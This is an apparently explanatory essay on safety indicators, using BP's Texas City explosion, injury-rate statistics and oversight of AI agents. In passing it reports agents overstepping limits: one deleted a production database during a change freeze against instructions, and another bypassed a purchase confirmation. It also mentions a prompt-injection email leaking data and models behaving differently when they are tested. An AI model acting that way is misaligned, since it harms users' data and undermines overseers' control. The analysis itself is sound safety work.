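# Leading indicators of AI deployment safety and how they can be gamed

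## What safety indicators measure and what counts as a serious agent failure

A safety indicator is a number an organization tracks to judge how well it controls the dangers of its work, such as injuries per year or overdue inspections. The choice of number matters because a plant can have an excellent injury record and still be close to an explosion, as BP's Texas City refinery was before the explosion there in March 2005.

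An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or using accounts, with limited human direction. The amount of direction varies a lot, and *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) treats autonomy as a matter of degree. Companies that build or use agents can easily count wrong answers, refusals and user complaints, but those counts may have little to do with the chance that an agent will one day destroy a database or break into another company's system. Anyone assessing a proposed measure therefore needs to know its predictive validity, which is whether a worse score now goes with more serious failures later. They also need to know how easily the measure can be gamed, which means improving the score without improving safety.

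### Two classes of hazard

Personal safety is the control of hazards that hurt individual workers, such as falls, electrocutions and vehicle accidents. Process safety is the control of fires, explosions and toxic releases from the plant's own process, any of which can kill many people at once. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2009) points out in *Thinking about process safety indicators* that most injuries and deaths at work come from personal hazards, so injury statistics mostly track how well a company prevents falls and crashes. A company can become very good at that while its pipes corrode. Hopkins adds that no airline treats its rate of staff injuries as a guide to whether its planes are safe.

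The distinction between leading and lagging indicators is a separate matter, and it concerns time. A lagging indicator counts harm or failures after they have happened. A leading indicator should show that safety is weakening before serious harm occurs. Hopkins sets the two distinctions against each other in a two-by-two table, because people so often run them together. With examples from his paper in the cells, it looks like this:

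| | Leading | Lagging |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal safety** | Safety audits done on time | Injury rate |
| **Process safety** | Equipment overdue for inspection | Fires, explosions, losses of containment |

(A loss of containment is an unplanned release of material from the pipes or vessels that should hold it.)

Hopkins uses the table to correct a common reading of Texas City. The independent panel that reviewed BP's US refineries after the explosion, led by James Baker, wrote that BP's reliance on lagging indicators had impaired its ability to notice worsening conditions. Hopkins agrees that BP watched a lagging indicator, its injury rate, but thinks the problem was that this rate measured the wrong hazard. By the same reasoning, a leading indicator of personal safety, such as whether ladder and vehicle audits were done on time, would not have helped BP's managers notice those conditions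 either. The panel's main recommendation supports Hopkins. The panel told BP to track the number of fires, explosions, losses of containment and process-related injuries, all of which are lagging indicators. BP already had some of these figures, and losses of containment at Texas City had risen from 399 to 607 in two years.

The usual advice to "find leading indicators" is therefore incomplete. It leaves open which hazard the indicator should lead.

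Specialists also disagree about what "leading" means. *Neither Leading Nor Lagging* (Mazri, 2024) reviews more than 20 contributions to the debate that Hopkins started and finds three incompatible meanings. Some authors draw the line at the accident, usually a loss of containment. Others draw it separately for each safeguard, and others call an indicator leading if it anticipates any change in how vulnerable the organization is. They also disagree about near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Many managers call near misses leading indicators because they come before accidents. *Why a near-miss is never a leading indicator!* (Travers, 2016) argues that they are lagging because a safeguard has already failed. Travers, who helped write the British regulator's guide on the subject, still considers the information much more important than the label. Hopkins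 also concludes that what matters is whether managers can use the number to judge how well the safeguards work.

### Barriers and their holes

A barrier is anything that should stop a hazard from becoming an accident. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) sorts barriers into engineered safeguards (alarms, automatic shutdowns), people (pilots, control room operators) and procedures. An AI agent's barriers fall into the same groups. A permission limit stops the agent from writing to certain files, a human reviewer must approve risky commands, and a company rule keeps agents away from live systems on certain days.

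Reason compared such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A single hole usually does no harm, because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes come from what Reason calls active failures, the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the system. Others come from latent conditions, which designers and managers create, often years earlier, such as understaffing, time pressure, unreliable alarms and procedures that nobody can follow. The case for leading indicators rests on latent conditions, because people can find them before an accident, whereas active failures are hard to foresee in detail.

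But a bad enough failure in one critical barrier can be sufficient by itself to cause an accident, according to *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from the British regulator HSE. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The instructions were a barrier, and evidently no other barrier stopped the command. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of such events, describes agent failures as failures of a whole system, in which the model's behavior combines with its credentials, its tools and the authority people have given it. If the same model had lacked write access to the production database, it could have made the same mistake without deleting any data.

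### Three ways to measure a barrier

Hopkins found three types of measure mixed together in the HSE guide, and pulled them apart. An activity measure counts safety work done. Failures found in checks are the share of barriers that fail when somebody tests them on purpose. Failures in use are the times a barrier fails during normal operation, whether or not harm follows. Each applies as well to an agent as to a refinery:

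| Measure | Refinery: safety-critical alarms | AI agent: human approval before it deletes data |
|---|---|---|
| **Activity measure** (type A) | Share of alarm tests done on schedule | Share of planned tests of the approval step done on schedule |
| **Failures found in checks** (type B) | Share of alarms that fail when tested | Share of staged deletions that go through without approval |
| **Failures in use** (type C) | Alarms that fail during normal operation | Deletions in ordinary work that went through without approval |

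Measures of testing activity and measures of equipment condition can rank plants in opposite orders. If one plant falls behind on its testing but all its equipment works, and another tests everything on time but finds much of it broken, an activity measure would rank the second plant higher. Activity measures are also the easiest to inflate, and Hopkins thinks this problem gets worse once bonuses depend on them.

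Hopkins ranks failures in use as the best of the three. Each one means that a hazard has passed through at least one barrier under real conditions, bringing the plant closer to an accident. Failures found in checks also reveal weaknesses, but only those the tester thought to look for.

Travers makes the idea of failure in use more exact with the example of an operator who intends to stop filling a tank at a level below its high-level alarm. Travers considers the filling control to have failed if the liquid rises past the intended level, even if it never reaches the alarm, because a well-run system should never need its alarm. Most people would see nothing to report in that case. Similarly, when a permission limit blocks an agent's attempt to delete a protected file, the limit has worked, but the layer before it (the model's instructions and training) has failed. A log of blocked attempts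 is therefore a record of failures in use in that earlier layer.

Some failures in use do little damage. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists among its motivating cases an unauthorized purchase by OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, that bypassed the user's confirmation. One unwanted purchase is a small loss, but the failure of the confirmation step is more worrying if the same step also guards larger payments.

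Counts like these need a denominator, because a barrier that fails in two of 40 approval requests is much less reliable than one that fails in two of 40,000. The counts also leave out failures that nobody notices, as may happen when an agent works through the night.

### How far upstream to count

Hopkins argues that counting accidents is even better than counting failures in use, wherever accidents happen often enough. The paper's example is Chinese coal mining, which by Hopkins's figure was killing well over 10,000 miners a year. If that industry doubled its safety audits and the death rate stayed the same, nobody should conclude that the mines had become safer.

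Major explosions at a single refinery are far too rare for counting them to be useful. If the true risk is one explosion in 50 years, the chance of a year without one is about 98 percent. If the risk doubles, the chance is still about 96 percent, so a year without an explosion is almost no evidence either way. Even ten such years in a row would not show which risk is the true one, because the chance of that is roughly 82 percent at the lower risk and 67 percent at the higher. Losses of containment are frequent enough to count. If a site has about 400 a year, and they occur independently, chance alone typically moves the total by about 20. A rise of 200 means that something has changed, though the change may be in how diligently people report.

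Hopkins's rule is therefore to start at the accident and move upstream, toward its causes, only until events are frequent enough to form a rate. Going further makes the indicator less relevant and has no benefit. Where to stop depends on how much the observer can see, which Hopkins calls a zoom effect. A national regulator can use deaths, a large company perhaps injuries, and a single site may have to use leaks. A company that runs a handful of AI agents might see no destroyed databases and three unapproved deletions in a year. Those are too few to form a rate, so it would have to move upstream to blocked attempts or to failures found in checks. The developer of the underlying model can see far more agents and could perhaps stop at unapproved deletions.

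The oil industry has a standard ladder of this kind. In testimony for the American Petroleum Institute, Keim described the institute's 2010 standard, RP 754, which sorts indicators into four tiers: larger losses of containment, smaller ones, challenges to safety systems, and operating discipline. People who monitor deployed AI are still asking for more basic guidance. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, held three workshops on the subject and recorded repeated calls for help with methods such as incident monitoring.

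The rule assumes that the frequent events share causes with the rare ones, and Mazri notes that nobody has shown that minor and major events occur in a fixed ratio in process safety. Some of the most informative warnings are also one-off events that can't be measured as a rate. Hopkins wants companies to investigate those as they occur, without trying to turn them into an indicator.

### Serious agent failures and ordinary faults

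A serious agent failure, the AI counterpart of a refinery explosion, is an event in which an agent's action causes, or could easily have caused, large or irreversible harm. For example, an agent might break into another system or destroy data.

Official definitions distinguish harm that occurred from harm that could have occurred. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, defines a serious AI incident as an event that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious violations of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm, including a near miss, is a serious AI hazard. The EU's AI Act has a similar list of harms, which the European Commission (2025) quotes in its draft guidelines.

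A serious agent failure is one that caused harm or could readily have caused it. Both count because the difference is often luck. HSE says the same of refineries, where a minor outcome often differs from a catastrophic one only by chance. "Readily" is narrower than "plausibly", since with enough imagination nearly any error could plausibly lead to harm. For example, an agent could readily have caused harm if it sent a valid delete command to the wrong database and only a recent backup saved the data.

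Demonstrations by researchers should be treated separately from incidents that caused harm. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. Kumar and colleagues record this as a demonstrated capability because there is no documented harm to a customer. They record the Replit deletion as realized harm. In Hopkins's terms, the Copilot case is a failure found in a check.

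Most of what appears on a company's dashboard is much milder: wrong answers, refusals of reasonable requests, complaints. An average over all tasks hides the difference, and Rabanser and colleagues object that a mean success rate treats a formatting error and a deleted file alike. They score safety as one minus the share of tasks with a violation times the average severity of those violations, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. Even this can mislead if a reader looks only at the result. Take an agent that breaks a minor rule in 20 percent of its tasks, and another that does something catastrophic in 5 percent:

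$$1 - 0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.95 \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.05 \times 1 = 0.95$$

The two agents get the same score, but no sensible company would treat them alike. Rabanser and colleagues guard against this by measuring the frequency and severity of violations separately. They also leave safety out of their overall reliability score because they consider violations a "tail phenomenon" that an average would hide.

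An agent's wrong answers are only partly like slips and falls at a refinery. A fall on the stairs and a vapor cloud usually have different causes, but one model produces both an agent's small errors and its large ones. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes how a small misreading of an instruction, harmless in a chat window, can lead a model with tools to modify data or alter permissions. Minor faults might therefore carry some information about serious failures, more than falls do about explosions, but this needs to be tested empirically because it doesn't follow from the definitions.

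### Where the refinery comparison holds and where it strains

In both settings the failures that matter most are rare and severe, so Rabanser and colleagues drew on aviation and nuclear power for their metrics (the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours). Both settings also rely on layers of barriers, so a near miss is evidence about which layers are weak. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside audits of AI companies, draws that lesson from safety-critical industries. There is also pressure to produce in both. An approval step slows an agent down, and speed is much of the reason for using an agent. Kasneci and Kasneci describe companies that keep a human reviewer who lacks the time, evidence or authority to refuse anything, which is the equivalent of Reason's understaffed ward.

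The comparison is weaker for trends over time. HSE's guide assumes that equipment wears out gradually, so a trend over several years is informative. Developers replace AI models within months, and each replacement can suddenly raise or lower the failure rate, so a series of counts that spans two models may not describe either one accurately. Measures of the barriers around the model stay useful for longer because a permission limit can remain in place through several models, although a new model may test it in new ways.

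Copies of one model are a harder problem because they are likely to fail together. Suppose three barriers each miss one dangerous action in 100. If they fail independently, one action in a million gets past all three. If they share a blind spot, the figure could be as high as one in 100. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) reports that safety science has moved beyond the Swiss cheese model because it assumes random failure. This is slightly unfair to James Reason, who developed the model, since he wrote that mishaps are "far from being random" and traced them to common conditions upstream. But the criticism does apply to anyone who multiplies the three probabilities together. A thousand copies of one model are likely to misread the same instruction in similar ways, and a monitor that runs on that model may miss the error too. However, a fault seen in one copy also warns operators about the others.

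An AI model may also recognize that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Travers concedes that refinery workers are more likely to follow a safe procedure while somebody watches, but a refinery's valves and alarms don't respond to an inspector's presence. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that compliance under one form of oversight may not carry over to another. Failures found in checks are therefore a weaker indicator when the checks test the model's own restraint. Evaluation awareness matters much less for a permission limit in ordinary software, which blocks a staged deletion and a real one by the same rule.

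## What accident investigations show about misleading safety records

In July 2004, managers at BP's Texas City refinery reported a "best ever" injury rate to the visiting chief executive of BP's refining and marketing business. Eight months later, on March 23, 2005, an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180. Two long inquiries followed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, traced the causes in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), using 370 interviews and more than 30,000 documents. Under its charter, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), or Baker panel, was not to assign blame or repeat the CSB's search for root causes.

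### How the tower overfilled

After a month of maintenance, a crew was restarting a unit that makes high-octane ingredients for gasoline. The unit included a distillation tower 170 feet (52 meters) tall. The written procedure called for about 6.5 feet of liquid in the bottom, and the level gauge covered only the lowest nine feet. If the liquid rose higher than that, operators had no easy way to tell how much the tower held.

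Liquid flowed into the tower for more than three hours while the outlet valve stayed shut. The control board operator had understood, from a rushed exchange by phone and radio, that the tower's heavy product should not go to storage. Once liquid completely covered the level gauge, its reading depended on the liquid's density, and technicians had not calibrated it for the right density. As the tower warmed, the reading fell from 97 percent to 78 percent while the real level climbed to 158 feet. The false reading seemed right to the operator, who expected the level to fall during warming.

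One high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on, but that was routine during startups of this tower. A separate backup alarm never sounded. The glass window for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to use for several years.

At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled over the top of the tower into a pipe that ran down its side. The weight of the liquid helped push open three relief valves, which in six minutes sent about 52,000 gallons toward a drum with an open vent stack. This "blowdown" system was a 1950s design with no flare to burn off the discharge. The drum filled, and liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated into a flammable cloud. A diesel pickup truck idling about 25 feet from the drum most likely ignited it. All 15 people killed were contractors in or near office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum, and none of them needed to be there for the startup.

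### What BP measured before the explosion

BP's managers had plenty of figures on the state of the refinery, and most of them were bad. The table gives the main ones as the CSB reports them. (The CSB took the counts of losses of containment from the Baker panel.)

| Measure | Figure | Who saw it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate | "Best ever" in July 2004; a third of the industry average before the explosion | Refinery managers and BP executives | Executives decided against further intervention |
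| Losses of containment | 399 in 2002, 607 in 2004 | BP tracked the count | BP did not manage it |
| Process-safety action items closed | 95% in 2002, 79% in 2004, against a target of 90% | The head of the refinery in 2004; refining executives in early 2005 | Managers added closure to the site's goals in early 2005 |
| Actions from incident investigations closed | 33% at the end of 2004 | Process safety staff tracked such measures | No effect on bonuses |
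| Losses from process accidents | $136 million in 2004 up to August, over 90% of the total for all BP refineries | Plant managers, August 2004 | More emphasis on workers following rules |
| Time equipment was fit to run | Last of 29 Gulf Coast refineries in 2004 | BP's vice presidents for refining, February 2005 | Refinery managers asked for more money in 2006 |
| Tower startups above the gauge's range | 15 of 19, April 2000 to March 2005 | Apparently no manager, though a computer stored the data | Nothing |
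| Serious releases from the unit's blowdown stack | 8, from 1994 to 2004 | Three were in no BP database; five were there as environmental releases | Two investigations as safety incidents |

Better reporting might explain part of the rise in losses of containment, but probably not all of it, because refinery staff wrote in March 2005 that the site was still not reporting every incident, for fear of the consequences. The Baker panel also thought BP's system probably led to underreporting of incidents and near misses.

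The most specific warning was how operators filled the tower during earlier startups. In 15 of 19 startups, they filled it past the top of the gauge's range, and in eight they kept it there for more than an hour. The 19 include the startup that ended in the explosion, so operators had also overfilled the tower in about 14 of the 18 before it. They erred on the high side because too little liquid could damage the furnace that heated the tower, and nobody had taught them that overfilling was dangerous too. Over five years, the high-level alarm was on for more than 50 hours and the low-level alarm for about five.

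Engineers and supervisors told the CSB that they hadn't known about these deviations. BP had a computer program that was supposed to alert managers whenever a unit ran outside its safe limits, but nobody had activated its reporting feature, and it had no upper limit for the liquid level in this tower. Refinery managers still cited the program in their safety reports to head office as an important way of controlling risk.

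Hopkins ranks failures in use as the best kind of measure. The blowdown releases were such failures, and some closely resembled the 2005 accident. Six of the eight produced a cloud of flammable vapor at or near the ground, and two led to fires. In February 1994 operators overfilled another tower in the same unit while a faulty gauge showed the wrong level, and vapor poured out of the same stack. Amoco owned the refinery at the time, and BP took it over after the two companies merged in 1999. The CSB's report is inconsistent about how many of the releases were investigated as safety incidents. One chapter lists two investigations, another lists three, and the executive summary mentions none. On any of these counts, the refinery learned very little from most of the releases.

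### Why the injury rate outweighed the other figures

The injury rate affected people's pay. In the refinery's bonus plan, cost targets made up 50 percent of the score and safety 10 percent. For 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the recordable injury rate. Leaks, broken instruments and overdue actions counted for nothing. (Closure of process-safety actions had counted until 2003, and the refinery's process safety manager said that it had fallen since then.)

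The official US injury rate leaves out deaths. BP also calculated a rate that included them, but it counted a death the same as any other recordable injury. Three people died at the refinery in 2004. Three deaths would raise such a rate by less than 0.2 per 100 workers, even if the calculation included only the site's roughly 1,800 BP employees in the workforce and left out contractors. BP increased the site's bonuses after that year.

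A number can mislead a company even if nobody has gamed it. BP may well have reported its injury rate honestly. The Baker panel credits the company with a significant improvement in personal safety and a relatively effective system for managing it. If that is right, BP's reliance on a fairly accurate number helped create what the panel calls "a false sense of confidence".

According to BP's vice president for health, safety and environment in refining, the company's executives considered intervening further at Texas City but did not, because injury rates had improved. In most accident reports it is hard to show that a bad indicator changed what anyone did, but here the CSB has testimony linking the injury rates to a decision.

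Managers thought the same way when they responded to bad news. In a 2001 presentation, they attributed 90 percent of the refinery's injuries to unsafe acts by workers. In 2003 auditors wrote that the refinery's equipment was in poor condition and that managers let safety actions go overdue, and BP responded with a program that mostly policed workers' behavior. In 2004 the refinery expanded a scheme in which employees watched each other work and reported what they saw. They made 48,000 observations that year. The observers did not usually look at process equipment or managers' actions, so they could have made many more observations without anyone learning that the tower's gauge was wrong.

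Bad news also dropped out of reports as they moved up the company. Staff combined safety reports from different refineries before they reached BP's chief executive. The 2004 summary of risks for the refining and marketing business described "real advancements" in safety and left out the three deaths and three major accidents at Texas City.

The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, also relied on injury rates. It directed many of its inspections at workplaces where they were high, and Texas City's rate was low. In 1998, OSHA made its only planned inspection of process safety at the refinery before the explosion. After the explosion, its inspectors found more than 300 willful violations, and BP paid a $21 million fine, then the largest in the agency's history.

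It is less certain how much of this was due to money. The CSB concluded that cost-cutting had impaired process safety, citing a 2002 internal BP analysis that linked the refinery's poor condition to a decade of falling maintenance spending. The Baker panel agreed that BP had not always provided enough resources, but did not find enough information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects.

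### Completed checklists and unfinished work

The refinery's records of safety work were unreliable too. On the day before the explosion, technicians began to test the unit's critical alarms, as the startup procedure required. A supervisor told them there was no time to finish, then initialed the procedure to show that the checks were complete. Another step required someone to confirm that the startup had enough staff. A trainee initialed it on a supervisor's orders, without any discussion of staffing. A supervisor also signed a statement that all the control valves worked, after hearing that a pressure valve was stuck.

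These people were in a hurry, but the CSB found the same habit in work that had no such deadline:

- The person responsible for appraising the unit's operators recorded that 100 percent of the appraisals had taken place. An audit put the figure at 25 percent.
- The maintenance software allowed staff to close a job when the work was unfinished.
- Managers certified the startup procedure as current every year, although it no longer matched how the unit ran.
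- A team reviewing the position of one of the trailers noted correctly that it was close enough to need a blast analysis. Nobody on the team knew how to do one, so they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior and its distance from a nearby warehouse.

The CSB calls this a "check the box" mentality. It's a serious problem for any activity measure, because a dashboard built on these records would have shown most of the work as done. It also makes the closure rate in the table less reliable. In 1994 managers closed a safety action because an engineer wrongly concluded that a contractor had reviewed all the pipes leading from the unit's relief valves. If other actions were also closed by mistake, the true figure for 2004 was lower than 79 percent.

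A poorly designed test of equipment can mislead too. The blowdown drum had its own high-level alarm, triggered by a float. Technicians often tested it by pushing the float up with a rod, which showed that the switch and wiring worked but not that the float would rise in liquid. After the explosion, investigators found that the float was corroded and had a hole in it. The alarm could pass every test and still fail to sound as the drum filled, as happened on March 23. A company that tests an AI agent's approval step by calling the approval function directly would make the same mistake if the agent can delete data without calling that function.

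### Warnings in writing

Several people at Texas City described the danger well before the explosion. In 2002 a new director, who thought the refinery's equipment was "in complete decline", ordered a study of its condition. The study team reported serious concerns about a major accident and cited more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in 2000 and 2001. (This count must use a narrower definition than the 399 losses of containment in 2002.) Executives in London received the study, and the refinery then started a large repair program, mostly for pipes, docks and storage tanks outside the process units.

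In late 2004 the head of the refinery hired the Telos Group, a consulting firm, to find out the "brutal facts" about its safety culture. Telos surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people. It reported that it had never seen such intense worry about catastrophe among the people who worked closest to the equipment. Workers said that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about explosions. They thought this was because an injury counted against a manager immediately, while the results of neglected maintenance might appear years later, when someone else was in charge. Senior contractors pointed to hazards they said they would not find at other plants in the area.

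The refinery's leaders accepted these findings and presented them to BP's vice presidents for refining in February 2005. Later that month the refinery's safety manager wrote in an email that "we are on the verge of something bigger happening". The site's safety plan, dated March 15, included a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". On March 17, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery sent supervisors a summary of the Telos results and added that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

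The people in charge at Texas City had a survey, an audit and several measures of process safety, and they believed much of what they read. But they still used the injury rate to judge whether the refinery was improving. Adding a better measure would not have been enough unless a bad result also obliged someone to act, for example by stopping a startup until the gauge worked.

### Longford, Grangemouth and Deepwater Horizon

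Other disasters have followed good injury records. In September 1998 an explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, in the Australian state of Victoria, killed two workers and cut off most of the state's gas supply for about two weeks. Hopkins, who wrote a book about the accident, reports that Esso had no lost-time injuries (ones that keep a worker off the job) in 1997 and won an industry award for it. About a month before the explosion, part of the plant had become dangerously cold, which was also how the fatal accident began. Staff didn't enter the earlier event in the incident reporting system, which in practice they used mainly for injuries.

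BP had a warning from its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, which had a large fire and two other serious incidents in 2000. Three senior BP engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published the lesson about injury rates in 2004, before the Texas City accident. They wrote that measures such as days away from work give a poor picture of process safety, and they recommended separate indicators for major hazards. The CSB found that many BP managers, including executives, knew little about the lessons from Grangemouth. The Baker panel called the similarities between Grangemouth and Texas City "striking".

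BP leased the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, from Transocean. On April 20, 2010, managers from both companies were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury. That evening the well blew out, and the explosion killed 11 workers. In its proxy statement the following spring, Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety, as measured by its rate of recordable incidents and a score for their potential severity. Its executives received about two-thirds of the maximum bonus for safety, which they gave to a fund for the victims' families after public criticism.

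Transocean's statement shows how insensitive a company-wide incident rate can be. In a company with thousands of workers, 11 deaths barely change the number of incidents per hour worked, so the rate could improve in the same year as the disaster it should have helped to prevent.

The cases are not fully independent evidence. BP was involved in three of the four, and people who write about injury rates tend to choose these examples because they fit the argument. Companies with bad injury records that later had explosions make less interesting stories, as do companies with good records and no explosions.

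### Hindsight and the plants that did not explode

An investigator who starts from an explosion already knows which of a refinery's many problems mattered. Managers at Texas City had 30 process units to look after and made between 1,500 and 2,000 changes a year that required a safety review. The level in one tower was a small part of that. The CSB criticizes BP for spending its repair money on docks and tanks when the process units were in poor condition. But the 2002 study had recommended spending most of the money on exactly those things. If a storage tank had exploded, an investigator might have asked why BP had not followed the study more closely. (The study team had also proposed a review of what the process units needed, and BP never did it, so the criticism still has some force.)

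Before March 2005, operators had filled the tower above the gauge's range about 14 times without an explosion, and they took this as evidence that the practice was safe. These overfills were nearly useless for predicting which startup would go wrong, because they happened in most startups. They were much more useful as evidence about a safety barrier, because they showed that the control on the tower's level failed in roughly three startups out of four. That left the relief valves and the blowdown drum to deal with any serious overfill.

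Selection is a bigger problem than hindsight. Accident reports cover plants that had accidents, so they can't show how many other plants had leaks and overdue repairs but never exploded. Suppose every refinery that explodes has these signs beforehand. If 10 percent of the refineries that don't explode also have them, seeing the signs should raise a manager's estimate of the odds of an explosion tenfold, but if 90 percent do, the estimate should rise by only about a tenth. A manager can't learn from the CSB's report which percentage is closer to the truth.

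The Baker panel's findings, though from a small comparison group, cast some doubt on using such signs as predictors. The panel found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five of BP's US refineries, including tolerance of serious departures from safe practice, but only Texas City had a disaster on this scale. The panel also noted that other companies used injury rates to judge process safety, and presumably many of them had no explosion. But Texas City does seem to have been worse than BP's other refineries. Over five years it accounted for 45 percent of the losses from process accidents at all of BP's refineries worldwide.

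A good reply to the charge of hindsight is that the warnings were written before the accident. In 2002 the study team warned of a major accident, and in 2004 the BP engineers published their criticism of injury rates. These documents show that informed people could see the danger at the time and say what kind of accident they feared.

This reply is weaker against the problem of selection, because the investigators went looking for warnings at a plant that had exploded. Other refineries may have equally gloomy plans in their files. Anyone could also have made the safety plan's forecast of a death within 12 to 18 months from the refinery's history alone, without knowing the state of its equipment. The refinery had recorded 23 deaths in the previous 30 years. If deaths came one at a time and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in 12 to 18 months would be between 54 and 68 percent. The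 real chance would be somewhat lower, because some accidents kill several people at once. The 2002 study is better evidence, because it gave a reason (the number of releases) and named the right type of accident.

The refinery had two more accidents in the five months after the March 2005 explosion. In July, a pipe failure in another unit caused a fire and a reported $30 million in damage. In August, a failure in a third unit cost $2 million. Both involved the kind of equipment problems that the studies and audits had described. The March explosion had already drawn attention to the refinery, so it could not have been singled out because of these later accidents. They therefore suggest that the refinery really was unusually dangerous, and that March 23 was not just bad luck at an ordinary plant.

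Texas City shows that a plant with a low injury rate can still have an explosion. But a single case can't show whether plants with lower injury rates have fewer explosions on average, or how much a rise in leaks should worry a manager. Answering those questions takes records from many plants, including those that had no accidents.

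## Statistical tests of whether indicators predict major accidents

*Linking OII and RMP data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2008) compared injuries and major accidents at 1,086 US facilities that stored dangerous chemicals. About 95 percent had no major accident during the study, so the sample includes the ordinary plants that accident investigations leave out.

Elliott and colleagues matched accident reports to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) with OSHA injury records for 1996–2000. The EPA required companies to report accidents at facilities that held more than a threshold amount of any of 140 toxic or flammable substances. The researchers counted an accident as major if it killed someone, did at least $100,000 of damage, harmed the environment, or made people evacuate or shelter indoors. Only 53 facilities had a major accident, and only about three had a fatal one.

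Those 53 facilities averaged 2.62 injuries and illnesses per 100 workers a year, compared with 3.46 at the others (p = .039, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4 percent of the time).

Injuries obviously don't protect a plant from explosions. The likely explanation is that different kinds of plant have different dangers. Poultry processors have many injuries but relatively small stocks of dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have few injuries and large stocks. The researchers scored each facility's hazard by comparing the largest amount of each chemical on site, $q_i$, with the reporting threshold for that chemical, $T_i$:

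$$H = \sum_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{T_i}$$

A plant that holds one chemical at four times its threshold gets a hazard score of 2, and a second chemical at twice its threshold adds 1. Regulators set lower thresholds for more dangerous substances, so the same weight of a more dangerous substance scores higher. Facilities with higher injury rates tended to have lower hazard scores (a rank correlation of −.437).

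After adjusting for hazard, the researchers found no significant association between injury rates and major accidents (p = .091). They also found no significant association when they looked at the 95 facilities where a chemical accident had injured someone (p = .14). Facilities with more than ten injuries per 100 workers may have had more of these accidents, but there were too few to be sure. The adjustment is fairly crude because the hazard score depends on the amounts stored and leaves out the condition of the equipment. The researchers could not use the facilities' own worst-case scenarios for security reasons.

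A company that compares its AI agents could make the same mistake. If it lets only its most reliable model work on live databases, the agents that destroy data will tend to be the ones with the lowest everyday error rates. Low error rates would then seem to predict data loss, unless the company compared agents with similar permissions.

### What 53 accidents could have revealed

A result that isn't significant may mean that there is no association, or that the study was too small to detect one. Suppose the odds of a major accident rise steadily with the injury rate. A rough calculation from the study's figures suggests that the researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the association only if an extra 4.7 injuries per 100 workers (one standard deviation in this sample) raised the odds by at least about 50 percent. If the increase were 20 percent, they would miss it about four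 times in five.

So the study can't rule out a modest link, but it makes a strong one unlikely, at least for accidents of this size. A manager would need a strong link to treat a low injury rate as proof of safety. Similarly, Elliott and colleagues found no support for the claim that a low injury rate is enough to show a low risk of major accidents, and limited support for the claim that a very high rate is a bad sign.

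The study also doesn't test prediction in the strict sense, because the injuries and the accidents come from the same five years. An injury in 2000 may have followed an accident in 1997. Some injuries may have happened in the accidents themselves.

### Chance in a single site's injury rate

A site's injury rate is also hard to interpret because it depends on a small number of events. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, show how much of it can be luck. (TRIR, the total recordable incident rate, is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 people work in a year.)

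They invent two companies. Company B has seven injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4. Company C has 24 in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8. Most clients would hire C. But if each company could repeat the year with the same people and the same precautions, it would get a different number of injuries. For a count of $x$ rare events, a good approximation to the 95 percent confidence interval is

$$x + 1.92 \pm 1.96\sqrt{x + 0.96}$$

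For B, this interval runs from 3.4 to 14.4 injuries. B worked 4.9 blocks of 200,000 hours, so the interval for its true rate is 0.69 to 2.95 injuries per block. C's interval is 0.54 to 1.19, which overlaps B's a great deal. Overlap alone doesn't settle whether the rates differ, but a direct test also shows no clear difference. If both companies had the same true rate, B would have seven or more of the 31 injuries about 13 percent of the time.

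Hallowell and colleagues calculate that a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 people working for a year, to state a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05, but companies routinely report such rates to two decimal places.

The facilities in the Elliott study had about 400 workers on average, so a typical rate of 3.42 injuries per 100 workers would mean about 14 injuries a year. In 19 years out of 20, chance alone would put the count between about 7 and 21, or a rate between 1.7 and 5.2. A plant could easily have its lowest rate ever without having changed anything. But the facilities differed from each other by much more than this, so the scarcity of accidents is probably a better explanation than luck in the injury counts for why Elliott and colleagues found so little.

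Hallowell and colleagues also had 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. They needed at least 100 months of data to predict a company's later injury rates from its past ones with reasonable accuracy. They conclude that the rate is "96-98% random", which goes too far if it means that precautions make no difference. Injury counts vary by chance around a true rate, and a company that halves its true rate will have half as many injuries on average, though it may take years to be sure that the rate has fallen.

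### The dispute over Heinrich's triangle

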